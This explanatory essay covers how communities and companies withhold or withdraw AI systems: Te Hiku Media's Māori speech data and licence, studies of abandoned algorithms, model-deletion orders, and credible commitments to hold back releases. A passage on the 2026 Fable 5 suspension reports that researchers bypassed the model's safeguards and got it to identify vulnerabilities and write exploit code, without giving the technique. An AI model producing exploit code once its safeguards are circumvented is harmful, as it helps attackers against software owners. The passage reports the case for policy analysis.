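Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five iwi. Over three decades it built a large archive of recordings of native speakers. Staff found transcribing them by hand very slow, and in 2018 Te Hiku received public funding to teach computers to do it.

Speech recognition software has to work for people whose voices it wasn't trained on, so it needs recordings of many speakers. Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded about 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku declined companies' offers for the data. One of its leaders explained in the presentation *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) that companies would profit and Māori would have "the privilege of being 'saved.'"

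Mahelona also criticises giving recordings to open collections such as Mozilla's Common Voice. He compares this to the 18th-century practice of taking artefacts and putting them in museums, and argues that privileged groups may benefit most from public goods. This is plausible for AI, because if Te Hiku published its recordings, a large company could train a model on them almost immediately, while a Māori school would lack the computers and engineers to do so.

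Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech software, and the Waikato team also relied on open-source tools. Te Hiku can consistently use open code while withholding its recordings, because the programmers chose to publish their own work, whereas Te Hiku would be publishing thousands of other people's voices. Still, both projects depend on an openness that they have decided not to extend to everyone.

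Te Hiku has built good technology despite its refusal. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on Nvidia's blog, reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate. Nvidia supplied some of the software, so it has an interest in a good figure, but Leoni and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, report a similar one. Their error rate fell from 27% to 10% as they improved the design and increased the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours.

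### What the Kaitiakitanga licence allows

Te Hiku shares some of its work under the Kaitiakitanga licence, which it wrote itself. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explains that Te Hiku is the guardian, not the owner, of the data people have entrusted to it. Anyone who uses the data must respect the people it came from, and any benefit must go back to them.

Outsiders who want the data must ask Te Hiku, which decides each request by tikanga, or Māori custom. It gives priority to Indigenous communities and to organisations committed to helping them revive their languages, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. So a Hawaiian language school would have a better chance than a company building a general voice assistant, though Te Hiku could still refuse the school.

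Te Hiku Media's guardianship terms vary by product. Under the licence for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, Te Hiku keeps guardianship of the tool and users keep guardianship of the recordings they upload. The same division applies to its API. With the Rongo app, however, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of data users share.

The Kaituhi licence lists forbidden uses and separately bans using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that ban, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts. But the ban also applies to a Māori developer from another iwi, who would need Te Hiku's agreement to do the same.

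Te Hiku calls this a "living license" and expects to change it. That is sensible, because nobody knows what AI developers will want to do with speech in ten years. But it makes the license less attractive to anyone planning a product, because a permitted use might not stay permitted.

Other organisations have adopted the idea. A New Zealand government lab, for example, uses the Kaitiakitanga licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that it doesn't get lost.

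### A better score and a worse model

Te Hiku has also held back its own models for internal reasons. Its engineers can't deploy a new speech recogniser until its language specialists think it is ready, and Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which the specialists withheld approval.

When a second person began to speak in an interview, the existing recogniser often failed to transcribe what was said until the first speaker resumed. The team built a one-hour test from radio news, trained a new model on examples of people taking turns speaking, and reduced the overall error rate.

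The language specialists then read the transcripts and found that the new model made errors with a feature of the northern dialect that earlier models had handled correctly. Many people in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *hakarongo* but write *whakarongo*. The new model sometimes transcribed *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

The specialists also noticed that the model confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense. They would have accepted this temporarily, because either word left the sentence grammatical. But they refused to accept a model that could not recognize the speech of people in Te Hiku's own region, whatever its overall score.

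The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write *h* for every *h* sound. They added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the fault and reduced the error rate further, and the specialists approved the model.

The decision shows what community authority can add to ordinary testing. An engineer looking only at the average would have released the new model, even though it worked worst for the people who supplied much of the archive. The example comes from Te Hiku's own paper. The specialists are also Te Hiku employees, so they are less independent of the developer than Waikato's three iwi. But Te Hiku answers to the five iwi that own it, and its specialists had a clear reason that any speaker of the dialect could check.

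### Why the community should decide

The argument behind these cases is that a community holds its language collectively, so its members should decide together whether others get control of it. Releasing a model of the language passes control to other people, who can copy the model, change it and sell what they make, so the community should decide whether to release it.

Keegan and Te Hiku mostly claim authority over particular recordings and the tools they built from them. Those recordings exist because people trusted a particular organisation with their voices. The broader claim that anyone can hold a language is harder to defend. Nobody needs permission to learn Māori, and about 30% of New Zealanders can speak more than a few words of it. A right to control every use of the language would be far too broad. The argument is therefore strong for a model of Katipa's voice and weaker for, say,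 a translation system trained on published government documents.

Even for recordings, one could object that individual consent is enough. Katipa is an adult who agreed to take part, and asking her tribe as well may seem patronising. Keegan answers that Katipa's way of speaking came from her ancestors and that she has a duty to protect it for her grandchildren. This may not persuade people who don't share this view of inheritance. But a release would also affect other people, since a convincing Waikato-Maniapoto voice could be used to speak for a community that never chose it.

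Asking permission has practical benefits too. Te Hiku says it could gather so much speech because Māori communities trusted it. If it had sold the first 310 hours, fewer people might have volunteered the next time. So even someone who only wants more and better Māori language technology has some reason to respect the community's authority.

### What large models have already learned

ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori. Winkless reports that their developers trained them, without asking permission, on text and audio that Māori communities and academics had produced. Withholding a voice in Waikato can't reverse this, and restricting one small model may seem pointless when the large ones have learned the language.

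But they have mainly learned its standard form, which schools and national television use. Keegan told 1News that such systems give a single, "clean" version of a culture that accepts several truths. Māori communities differ, for example, on whether the star Puanga or the star cluster Matariki marks the new year. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, similarly complains in Te Ao Māori News that large companies' tools turn many dialects into one. These companies have less dialect audio than any other material, so a community's recordings are still worth protecting.

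The objection does show that waiting can work against Keegan's aims. He wants young people to hear a computer speak the way their grandparents do. While the voice he built stays private, they will mostly hear the standard version from companies that never consulted anyone. If that lasts for years, the dialect may lose ground to the systems he wanted that voice to compete with.

### Who speaks for a people

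Keegan thinks that families, *hapū* (clans) and iwi should all have a say in the voice. He hasn't said publicly how he would decide if they disagreed, such as whether the voice would stay private if two of the three iwi accepted a plan and the third refused. Requiring all three to agree would protect each iwi but let any one of them block the others.

Even within an iwi, the people who attend meetings may not represent everyone. Te Hiku reports that 84% of the members of its five iwi live outside the far north. Young people at the November summit wanted to take part in the decisions that others make about AI. Māori experts also disagree about what form protection should take. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) proposed five alternatives to Te Hiku's licence and argued that discussions of data sovereignty had relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society and ignored traditional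 models of ownership.

These are real problems, but they don't show that the developer should decide. Citizens of a nation also disagree about who represents them, and that doesn't give a foreign company the right to write their laws. Iwi are established bodies that already make collective decisions. Because it is uncertain who has authority, Keegan has good reason to agree on a procedure early, including who votes and what happens after a deadlock.

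Google moved faster in July 2026, when it introduced a New Zealand voice for Google Maps that speaks English and pronounces Māori place names correctly. It worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the government's Māori Language Commission. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that the commission is the first guardian of the word list and a wider group will take over later. According to FutureFive's *Google Maps adds Kiwi voice for te reo Māori names* (2026), Google also wants Māori researchers and communities to have access to the list.

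An interim guardian made sense for Google Maps because place names are public and Google used public data. A recognisable person's voice is more sensitive, and a national commission can't easily speak for three particular iwi. Still, the iwi could appoint an interim guardian and allow a limited trial while they settle the remaining questions.

### Learners who have to wait

Te Hiku's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that communities which withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may also keep it from their own people, which stops it from passing to the next generation. For a language with few fluent speakers, this could do more damage than misuse by a company.

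Some people need the technology more urgently than learners do. Geneva Hakaraia-Tino, who has cerebral palsy and communicates through a speech-generating device, led a project to create the first Māori voice for such devices, according to New Zealand's Ministry of Māori Development (Te Puni Kōkiri, 2023). Without such a voice, a Māori person who can't speak has to use a device that speaks English or mispronounces Māori.

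Te Hiku helped to make that voice, so an organization can help people without releasing everything. Gated access fits this case well, because a guardian can approve a device for disabled speakers and still reject a request from an advertising company. But it works only if guardians answer requests quickly. A learner can tolerate waiting a year for a dialect voice, but someone who needs a voice to talk to their family shouldn't have to wait that long.

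### Copying and enforcement

A licence binds people who accept it, and a company that scrapes recordings from the internet may never read the terms. Even if the company breaks them knowingly, the community has to find the copied recordings in a huge training set and then pay lawyers, possibly in another country. Te Hiku describes the licence as an attempt to keep Māori authority over data "in a Western construct", so Te Hiku may eventually need a Western court to enforce it.

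Te Hiku keeps control in practice mostly by holding the data and running the tools itself. If a customer misuses Kaituhi, Te Hiku can close the account. Honest users can check the licence to see what they may do, and Te Hiku can cite it as a reason to act, but it would offer much less protection if the recordings were already public.

Someone can copy a synthetic voice even if it is only available through a website. Keegan and Eng needed less than eight hours of audio to build a convincing voice in the Waikato project, so a user with unlimited access could generate that much speech and train an imitation. The copy would probably sound a little worse, but it would be permanently outside the iwi's control. The host could reduce the risk by limiting how much speech each user can generate and checking for unusual accounts.

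### Paying for independence

Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, has given the Waikato project website hosting and enough computing power to run the voice for a year, according to Winkless. After that, somebody will have to pay each month to keep it available to the public. If the iwi accept guardianship of the voice, they could find that they have to cover that cost too.

Piper can run on a local computer, so a cheap alternative would be for each user to run the voice at home. But then every user would have a copy of the model, and the iwi would lose the control they had waited for. A compromise would be to put the model on a few computers in schools and on marae (communal meeting grounds), where people the iwi trust could look after it.

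Te Hiku has relied heavily on the state. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment is funding Papa Reo, Te Hiku's platform for Indigenous language tools, for seven years. The funding has let Te Hiku refuse commercial offers, but a later government could decide not to renew it. A gift from Google carries a similar risk even without conditions, because a project hoping for another may hesitate to criticise the company. Nothing suggests that this has happened to Keegan, who openly criticises large technology companies.

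### African licences that allow commercial use

Some licences for African-language data try to solve the money problem by allowing commercial use under certain conditions. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) sets easier conditions for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users in rich countries, who are expected to share benefits with the communities the data comes from. The Esethu licence, first used for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, also allows conditional commercial use, and the income is meant to pay for collecting more data.

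Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, a company must ask Te Hiku for permission, and Te Hiku may refuse. Under NOODL or Esethu, the data's suppliers set most of the terms in advance, so a company can see what it will have to do. This approach trades some control for income and quicker access. It works well if the main complaint is that foreign companies profit from a language without paying. It does much less for Keegan, who worries about who gets to shape the language and would presumably not be reassured by a fee.

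The size of the community also matters. Millions of people speak isiXhosa, and no small group of bodies could consider every request on their behalf, so published terms are more practical. Keegan, by contrast, has three iwi to consult about one woman's voice. Catalan differs even more from his case, because it has far more speakers than Māori and the support of a regional government. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has released a Catalan voice system covering several dialects.

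Commercial terms may prevent some misuse by giving honest companies a lawful alternative to scraping. They can't stop companies willing to scrape anyway, and a community that publishes its recordings to attract paying customers also makes them easier to steal.

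## Taking a system out of service

Withdrawing an AI system is usually harder than withholding one, because people already depend on it. Withholding a model disappoints those who hoped to use it, but switching one off may also break customers' software. The developer also has to decide what to do with everything the system learned and produced while it was running.

### The steps of decommissioning

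Decommissioning starts with ending access. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off all users within minutes by no longer accepting requests, or it can end access in stages. OpenAI gave companies that used Sora's API about five months longer than people who used the app, presumably because the companies needed time to rewrite their software.

People who relied on a withdrawn system need a replacement. Several US states used algorithms to decide how much home care disabled people would receive. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials scrambled to find another way to allocate care when courts ruled these algorithms illegal. Organisations found it much easier to drop stand-alone products such as chatbots. Johnson and colleagues recommend that whoever runs an algorithm plan and budget for a replacement before they need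 one.

The developer also has to decide what happens to the users' data, the model's weights and any systems derived from the model, such as versions adapted by customers. Keeping the weights makes it easy to restart the service, but there can be good reasons to keep them, such as letting investigators find out why the system harmed someone. Switching off the original model does not affect a newer model that learned from its outputs.

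A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, and may not be able to withdraw permission to use them. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) discusses licences that a developer cannot revoke, which leave users free to ignore a request to stop using the model.

### Why organisations abandon systems

Chappidi and Singh first looked for the reasons in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of harms and controversies involving AI, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the recorded responses of organisations for words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 in which no AI system was involved or the organisation had not really abandoned the system, and coded the reasons in the other 91. Organisations had dropped 77 of these systems, or 85%, after deployment.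 Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases, most often concerns about discrimination or privacy.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five more that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Only one of the 12 was abandoned at the deployment stage.

| Reason | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (17 systems) |
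|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, experts or campaigners | 49–53% | 47% |
| Law and regulation | 41–42% | 6% |
| Technical problems in development | 25–29% | 82% |
| Organisational problems | 3–11% | 53% |
| Shortage of money, expertise, time or computing power | 4% | 53% |

Many systems had several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Ranges appear where Chappidi and Singh give different counts in their text and table.

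The two columns differ so much largely because their systems were selected in different ways. A system usually enters an incident database after it has harmed or alarmed someone in public. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 systems, 100 for ethical reasons and 900 for technical ones. If journalists hear about half of the first group and 1% of the second, the database will contain 50 ethical cases and nine technical ones. Ethical concerns would then account for about 85% of the cases in the database but only 10% of all abandoned systems.

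Outsiders also see only some of an organisation's reasons for withdrawing a system. Critics objected that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Someone inside the project might have given other reasons.

The survey has its own bias, because respondents volunteered through professional networks and it is easier to report that a project ran out of data than that it would have hurt people. It also covers only 17 systems, so a single case changes each figure by about six percentage points. Nobody knows what share of abandoned systems were dropped for ethical reasons. But the survey is a good reason not to assume, without other evidence, that a system was abandoned because of concern about harm.

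### How campaigns against algorithms proceed

Johnson and colleagues studied how organisations come to abandon an algorithm that critics consider harmful. They built timelines of 40 campaigns from sources such as news reports and court documents, and found six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

A report revealed to the public that Pittsburgh had spent more than a year testing software that predicts where crime will happen (discovery). Students then used a public records request to learn that the city had not properly consulted the communities it was policing (diagnosis).

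Dissemination means getting wider attention, and it can work quickly. Oregon had spent four years testing a tool that predicted child maltreatment, but decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Dialogue begins when the organisation answers its critics, which it sometimes does badly. After a user reported harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by a US eating disorder charity, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.

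The organisation then decides whether to repair the algorithm, leave it alone or abandon it, unless a court or legislature decides first. The "death" phase covers the winding down and any attempt to compensate people. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones, and Johnson and colleagues do not offer the six phases as a plan for campaigners.

Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms by the time of the study. This proportion cannot be generalised, because the researchers chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it, so PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts as abandoned even though dozens of American cities still had contracts for it after others had cancelled theirs.

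Most of the organisations that gave up an algorithm did so by choice. Going to court took much longer, often years. Lawyers for home care recipients in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to get a settlement. Public criticism was faster, but it works best when people know that an algorithm is judging them, and a family under investigation may never learn that software gave it a risk score.

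### Systems that come back

Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the system had returned or had never completely stopped. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later. Some survey respondents also expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects once they had more time or staff.

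Chappidi and Singh call this "resurrection" a likely outcome. They don't calculate how often it happens, and the rate can't be calculated from the 52 exclusions because some of those cases never involved an AI system. The examples show that a customer's decision to stop using a system doesn't bind the seller. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica. According to Johnson and colleagues, another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of its algorithms.

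It can be reasonable for a developer to return a system to service if it has fixed the problem. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, kept its product but removed the part that analysed faces. That may satisfy a critic who objected to face analysis, but not one who thinks software shouldn't screen applicants at all.

### Facebook's face templates

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photos and delete more than a billion face templates, the stored measurements the system used to identify people. DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system* estimates that about 640 million daily users had turned the feature on. Pesenti (2021) acknowledged in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that the site's automatic picture descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people in a photo.

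Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook's parent company, Meta, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules as reasons for the shutdown. Meta had a financial reason too, since its use of face recognition had already led to a $650 million settlement. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) also reports that Meta intended to keep DeepFace, the software behind the feature.

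Once Facebook deleted the templates, nobody could steal or misuse them, which protected users. But deleting so many templates was less of an obstacle to bringing the system back than it might seem, because Facebook still had the software and its users' photos and could in principle have calculated new ones. It also wasn't giving up face recognition entirely. Bryant's *Facebook to close its facial recognition system* quotes Pesenti as describing a move towards "narrower forms of personal authentication", such as checking that the person opening an account is its owner.

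Pesenti cited the lack of clear rules as a reason for the shutdown, but he did not promise to keep the feature off until such rules existed or to restore it once they did.

### Microsoft's emotion recognition

In 2022, Microsoft retired software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. It closed the feature to new customers first and gave existing ones time to remove it from their products. This was an orderly way to withdraw a feature that other companies' software depended on.

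Emotion recognition is harder to repair than face recognition. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so engineers can measure a face recognition system's errors and reduce them. A smile can mean happiness, politeness or embarrassment, and it is often impossible to tell which from a photo alone. Chappidi and Singh list being unable to measure what a system is supposed to predict as one of the technical reasons for abandoning it. One of their cases is an algorithm for predicting criminality, which its developers abandoned only after they had built it. It makes little sense to pause such a system and wait for a better version if nobody can tell whether the new version is better, so retiring it is more appropriate.

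### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW.

Anthropic reports that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed that such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, according to Pygas (2026), in *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*

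Anthropic's later tests support its objection. Every other model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If the results are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers while taking a useful model away from everyone else. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it names the models, so other researchers with the details of the technique could repeat the comparison.

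Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Some American organisations that the government had accepted regained access after it gave approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It had also promised to give government officials early access to test important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with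 US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Only the classifier addressed the fault that prompted the order. The promises mostly concerned future models, so it is unclear whether a technical fix alone would have been enough. Anthropic also says government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell what standard Fable 5 had failed.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. A company that wants to avoid another shutdown would benefit from a lenient scale, but publishing the scale would let outsiders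 check whether the next order is proportionate.

### What outlasts a shutdown

Switching off a system doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In 2020 the pandemic prevented students from sitting A levels, British school-leaving exams taken in more than 160 countries. The exam boards asked teachers to grade each student and to rank the students in each subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, based partly on each school's past results. After worldwide protests, the boards dropped the algorithm and promised that no student would get a lower grade than the teacher had given.

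For *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about what followed. All of the students' grades stayed the same or improved. But the teachers had set their grades while ranking students for the algorithm, and nobody graded the students again. A teacher with two equally good students might have given one an A and the other a B because the form did not allow a tie, and the B would have remained after the algorithm was gone. Ehsan and colleagues call this lasting effect an "algorithmic imprint".

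Every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking. The researchers had introduced the idea of an imprint and asked them to remember events from a year or more earlier, which weakens their agreement as evidence. But the main point doesn't depend on their memories, because the boards kept grades that teachers had produced for the algorithm.

Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations didn't revisit past decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not reconsider applicants an algorithm had rejected. The Dutch government was an exception. It paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Ehsan and colleagues describe a technical imprint at Facebook, where models trained on the face data remained after the public feature closed.

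### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or, often in copyright cases, model destruction. When a company has collected data deceptively, the FTC may tell it to delete all "affected work product", including models trained on the data. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) lists cases against Everalbum, Kurbo, Amazon's Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

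*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) describes FTC action that covered both data from people who had deleted their accounts and the models and algorithms derived from that data. The model for Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), had illegally used children's health information, according to *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024).

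A company that had to delete only the data would keep most of what it gained. Suppose it could license some recordings for $5 million, or take them without permission and expect to pay $1 million in fines. If it can delete the recordings later and keep the model trained on them, taking them is cheaper. *Position* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the penalty has to apply to the model itself.

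Destroying a model may be excessive if only a small part of its training data was unlawful. Removing just that part's influence is difficult, because training spreads it across the model's parameters. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes one solution, in which the developer divides its data into parts, trains a smaller model on each and averages their outputs. If one part contains unlawful data, the developer drops the model trained on it. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and each smaller model learns from less data. Developers can also try "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to remove the data's effect, but a regulator would then need a way to check whether the effect is gone.

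An FTC order to destroy a model is much less effective once the weights are public, because the company can delete only its own copies. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had already published a model it was supposed to destroy. If publishing early carries no extra penalty, a company that fears such an order has a reason to publish first.

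### What a decommissioning notice should contain

Most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied never publicly explained why they had abandoned an algorithm. A credible notice would give the following information:

- which versions of the system will close, for whom, and on what dates
- who made the decision and why, including any government order or lawsuit
- what users can move to, and how long they will have help
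- which data, weights and derived models the developer will delete, and which it will keep
- whether the developer will go on using the system itself or selling it to other customers
- how people can challenge decisions that the system has already made about them
- what would have to change before the system could return, and who would judge that, or a statement that it will not return

A developer that has to shut a system down within hours can't prepare all of this in time, but it can state the cause immediately and publish the rest later. Anthropic could not have promised a return date for Fable 5, because the government controlled that date.

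Customers can see whether a service has closed on the promised day. A company's claim to have deleted a model is much harder to verify, because an auditor can confirm that the files are gone from one set of computers but not that nobody has kept a copy elsewhere.

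## What makes a promise to hold back believable

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a promise not to release one is easier to check than a promise to delete one. But developers usually make such promises when they are easy to keep, which creates a commitment problem. Suppose a company promises in January not to sell its next model until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. It has no model to sell at the time, but by October it has one, a rival is about to launch, and the tests will take another three months. The company now has far more reason to break its promise than it did in January, as anyone who heard the promise could have predicted.

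In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible if the other side believes it will be kept. In game theory, the other side believes this because keeping the commitment will be the rational choice when the time comes.

Two difficulties they describe also affect companies. In the "power shift problem", a penalty that looks heavy to someone today may look trivial once they have become much richer or stronger. In the "type shift problem", intentions change because new people take over or the same people start to want something else. A chief executive who sincerely promises to hold back may be unable to commit a successor to doing the same.

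In his notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak complains that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) never discusses incentives. He argues that the company's founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they will resist needs a justification.

People have three reasons to doubt a promise to hold back: the developer may not be sincere, outsiders may be unable to see whether the release condition has been met, and the consequences of breaking the promise may be too mild. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, an independent test can show that the safeguards fail, but the developer may release the model anyway, and a large fine doesn't help if nobody can tell when the developer owes it.

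### Four kinds of costly signal

A dishonest developer can promise as easily as an honest one, so a promise alone is weak evidence of intent. A costly signal is stronger evidence because it is an act whose losses someone without that intent would not accept. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They use four categories from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which differ in when the sender takes the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

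| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise on the cost | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Avoids it | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Recovers some or all of it | Investing in more interpretable models |

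In 2020 Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police without the law it had asked for, and breaking that promise would embarrass it. That makes the promise believable only if somebody would punish the company for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. An AI company's customers may be just as forgiving, since the people who most want a model are unlikely to complain that it came out early.

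Sunk costs are evidence of what a developer wanted when it paid, but they give it no reason to keep its promise later. If it spends $50 million on a testing laboratory, the money is gone whether or not it holds back. Patell and Guest think this is poor evidence when the prize is enormous, because an aggressive state has the most to gain from looking restrained and will gladly pay too. The objection is weaker for an ordinary company. A developer that plans to use the laboratory gets more for its $50 million than one that only wants to look restrained, so fewer insincere developers will think it worth the price.

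Instalment costs are just as easy to imitate, according to Patell and Guest. But a developer that pays outside inspectors every year at least gives people recent evidence of its commitment to safety. If new managers lose interest and cancel the inspections, outsiders may notice.

Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are costs a developer can recover later. For example, it might spend extra to make its models interpretable, meaning that researchers can understand how the models reach their outputs, and recover the money by finding faults sooner. Patell and Guest suggest a stricter version for states, in which a government puts assets in escrow, under someone else's control, and loses them if it breaks its commitment.

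An AI developer could make its promise more believable by putting money in escrow. Suppose it deposits $1 billion and gets it back when an independent laboratory confirms that its safeguards have passed. If the money could have earned 5% elsewhere, a year's wait costs an honest developer $50 million, while a developer caught breaking the promise loses the whole billion. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs like this one among the more promising signals, but they warn that such escrow has little precedent and that even a large deposit may be smaller than the gain from breaking the promise.

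They also consider a foreclosure guarantee, which removes a developer's option to break its promise. For example, a developer could give an outside body the only copy of a model's weights, so that it could not release the model by itself. But it might still have another copy, or a similar model, that outsiders didn't know about.

A signal can also become easier or harder to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show, and how its meaning shifts when people have an incentive to send it. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after it called Mythos too dangerous to release. That doesn't prove the announcement caused the rise. But if withholding a model adds more to a company's value than the lost sales take away, an insincere rival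 would have reason to do the same.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but chose not to release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2026 that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks, NDTV reports. He called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Claude reached the public in March 2023.

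In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used Anthropic's delay as an example of a costly signal. In their view, it showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to cause (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). They class the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

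The label "instalment cost" doesn't fit very well, because a sender has to bear an instalment cost whatever it does, whereas Anthropic could have stopped losing revenue on any day by releasing Claude. This arguably makes the delay better evidence of sincerity, since the company had to keep choosing to wait. But Anthropic may not have known how much revenue it was giving up, because nobody had shown before ChatGPT that a chatbot could attract such a huge audience.

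According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Anthropic relented once a rival had released ChatGPT. This is consistent with Amodei's explanation, since Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by staying out of the market. But a commenter in *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Claude's limited public deployment came about two months after the collapse of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before an investment by Google. Anthropic may therefore have needed money, though another participant doubted it. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so it is unclear from the dates which mattered more.

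Whatever Anthropic's motives, outsiders could learn very little from its sacrifice in 2022 because the company had not announced it. Competitors couldn't respond to it, and the public couldn't hold Anthropic to a condition it had never published. By the time *Decoding Intentions* appeared, Claude had been on the market for seven months. A sacrifice that becomes known later can still improve a company's reputation and make its next promise easier to believe. But outsiders then have to rely heavily on the company's own explanation, and many companies have an unreleased prototype that they could later claim to have withheld out of restraint.

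Because Anthropic had not published a condition, people could also argue about the release itself. The report describes Anthropic as waiting for a similarly capable product. In another forum discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of AI development but not at it. Claude seemed to the commenter to be ahead of anything the public could use when it came out. If Anthropic had said in 2022 which comparison it would use, people could have checked whether the release met the condition.

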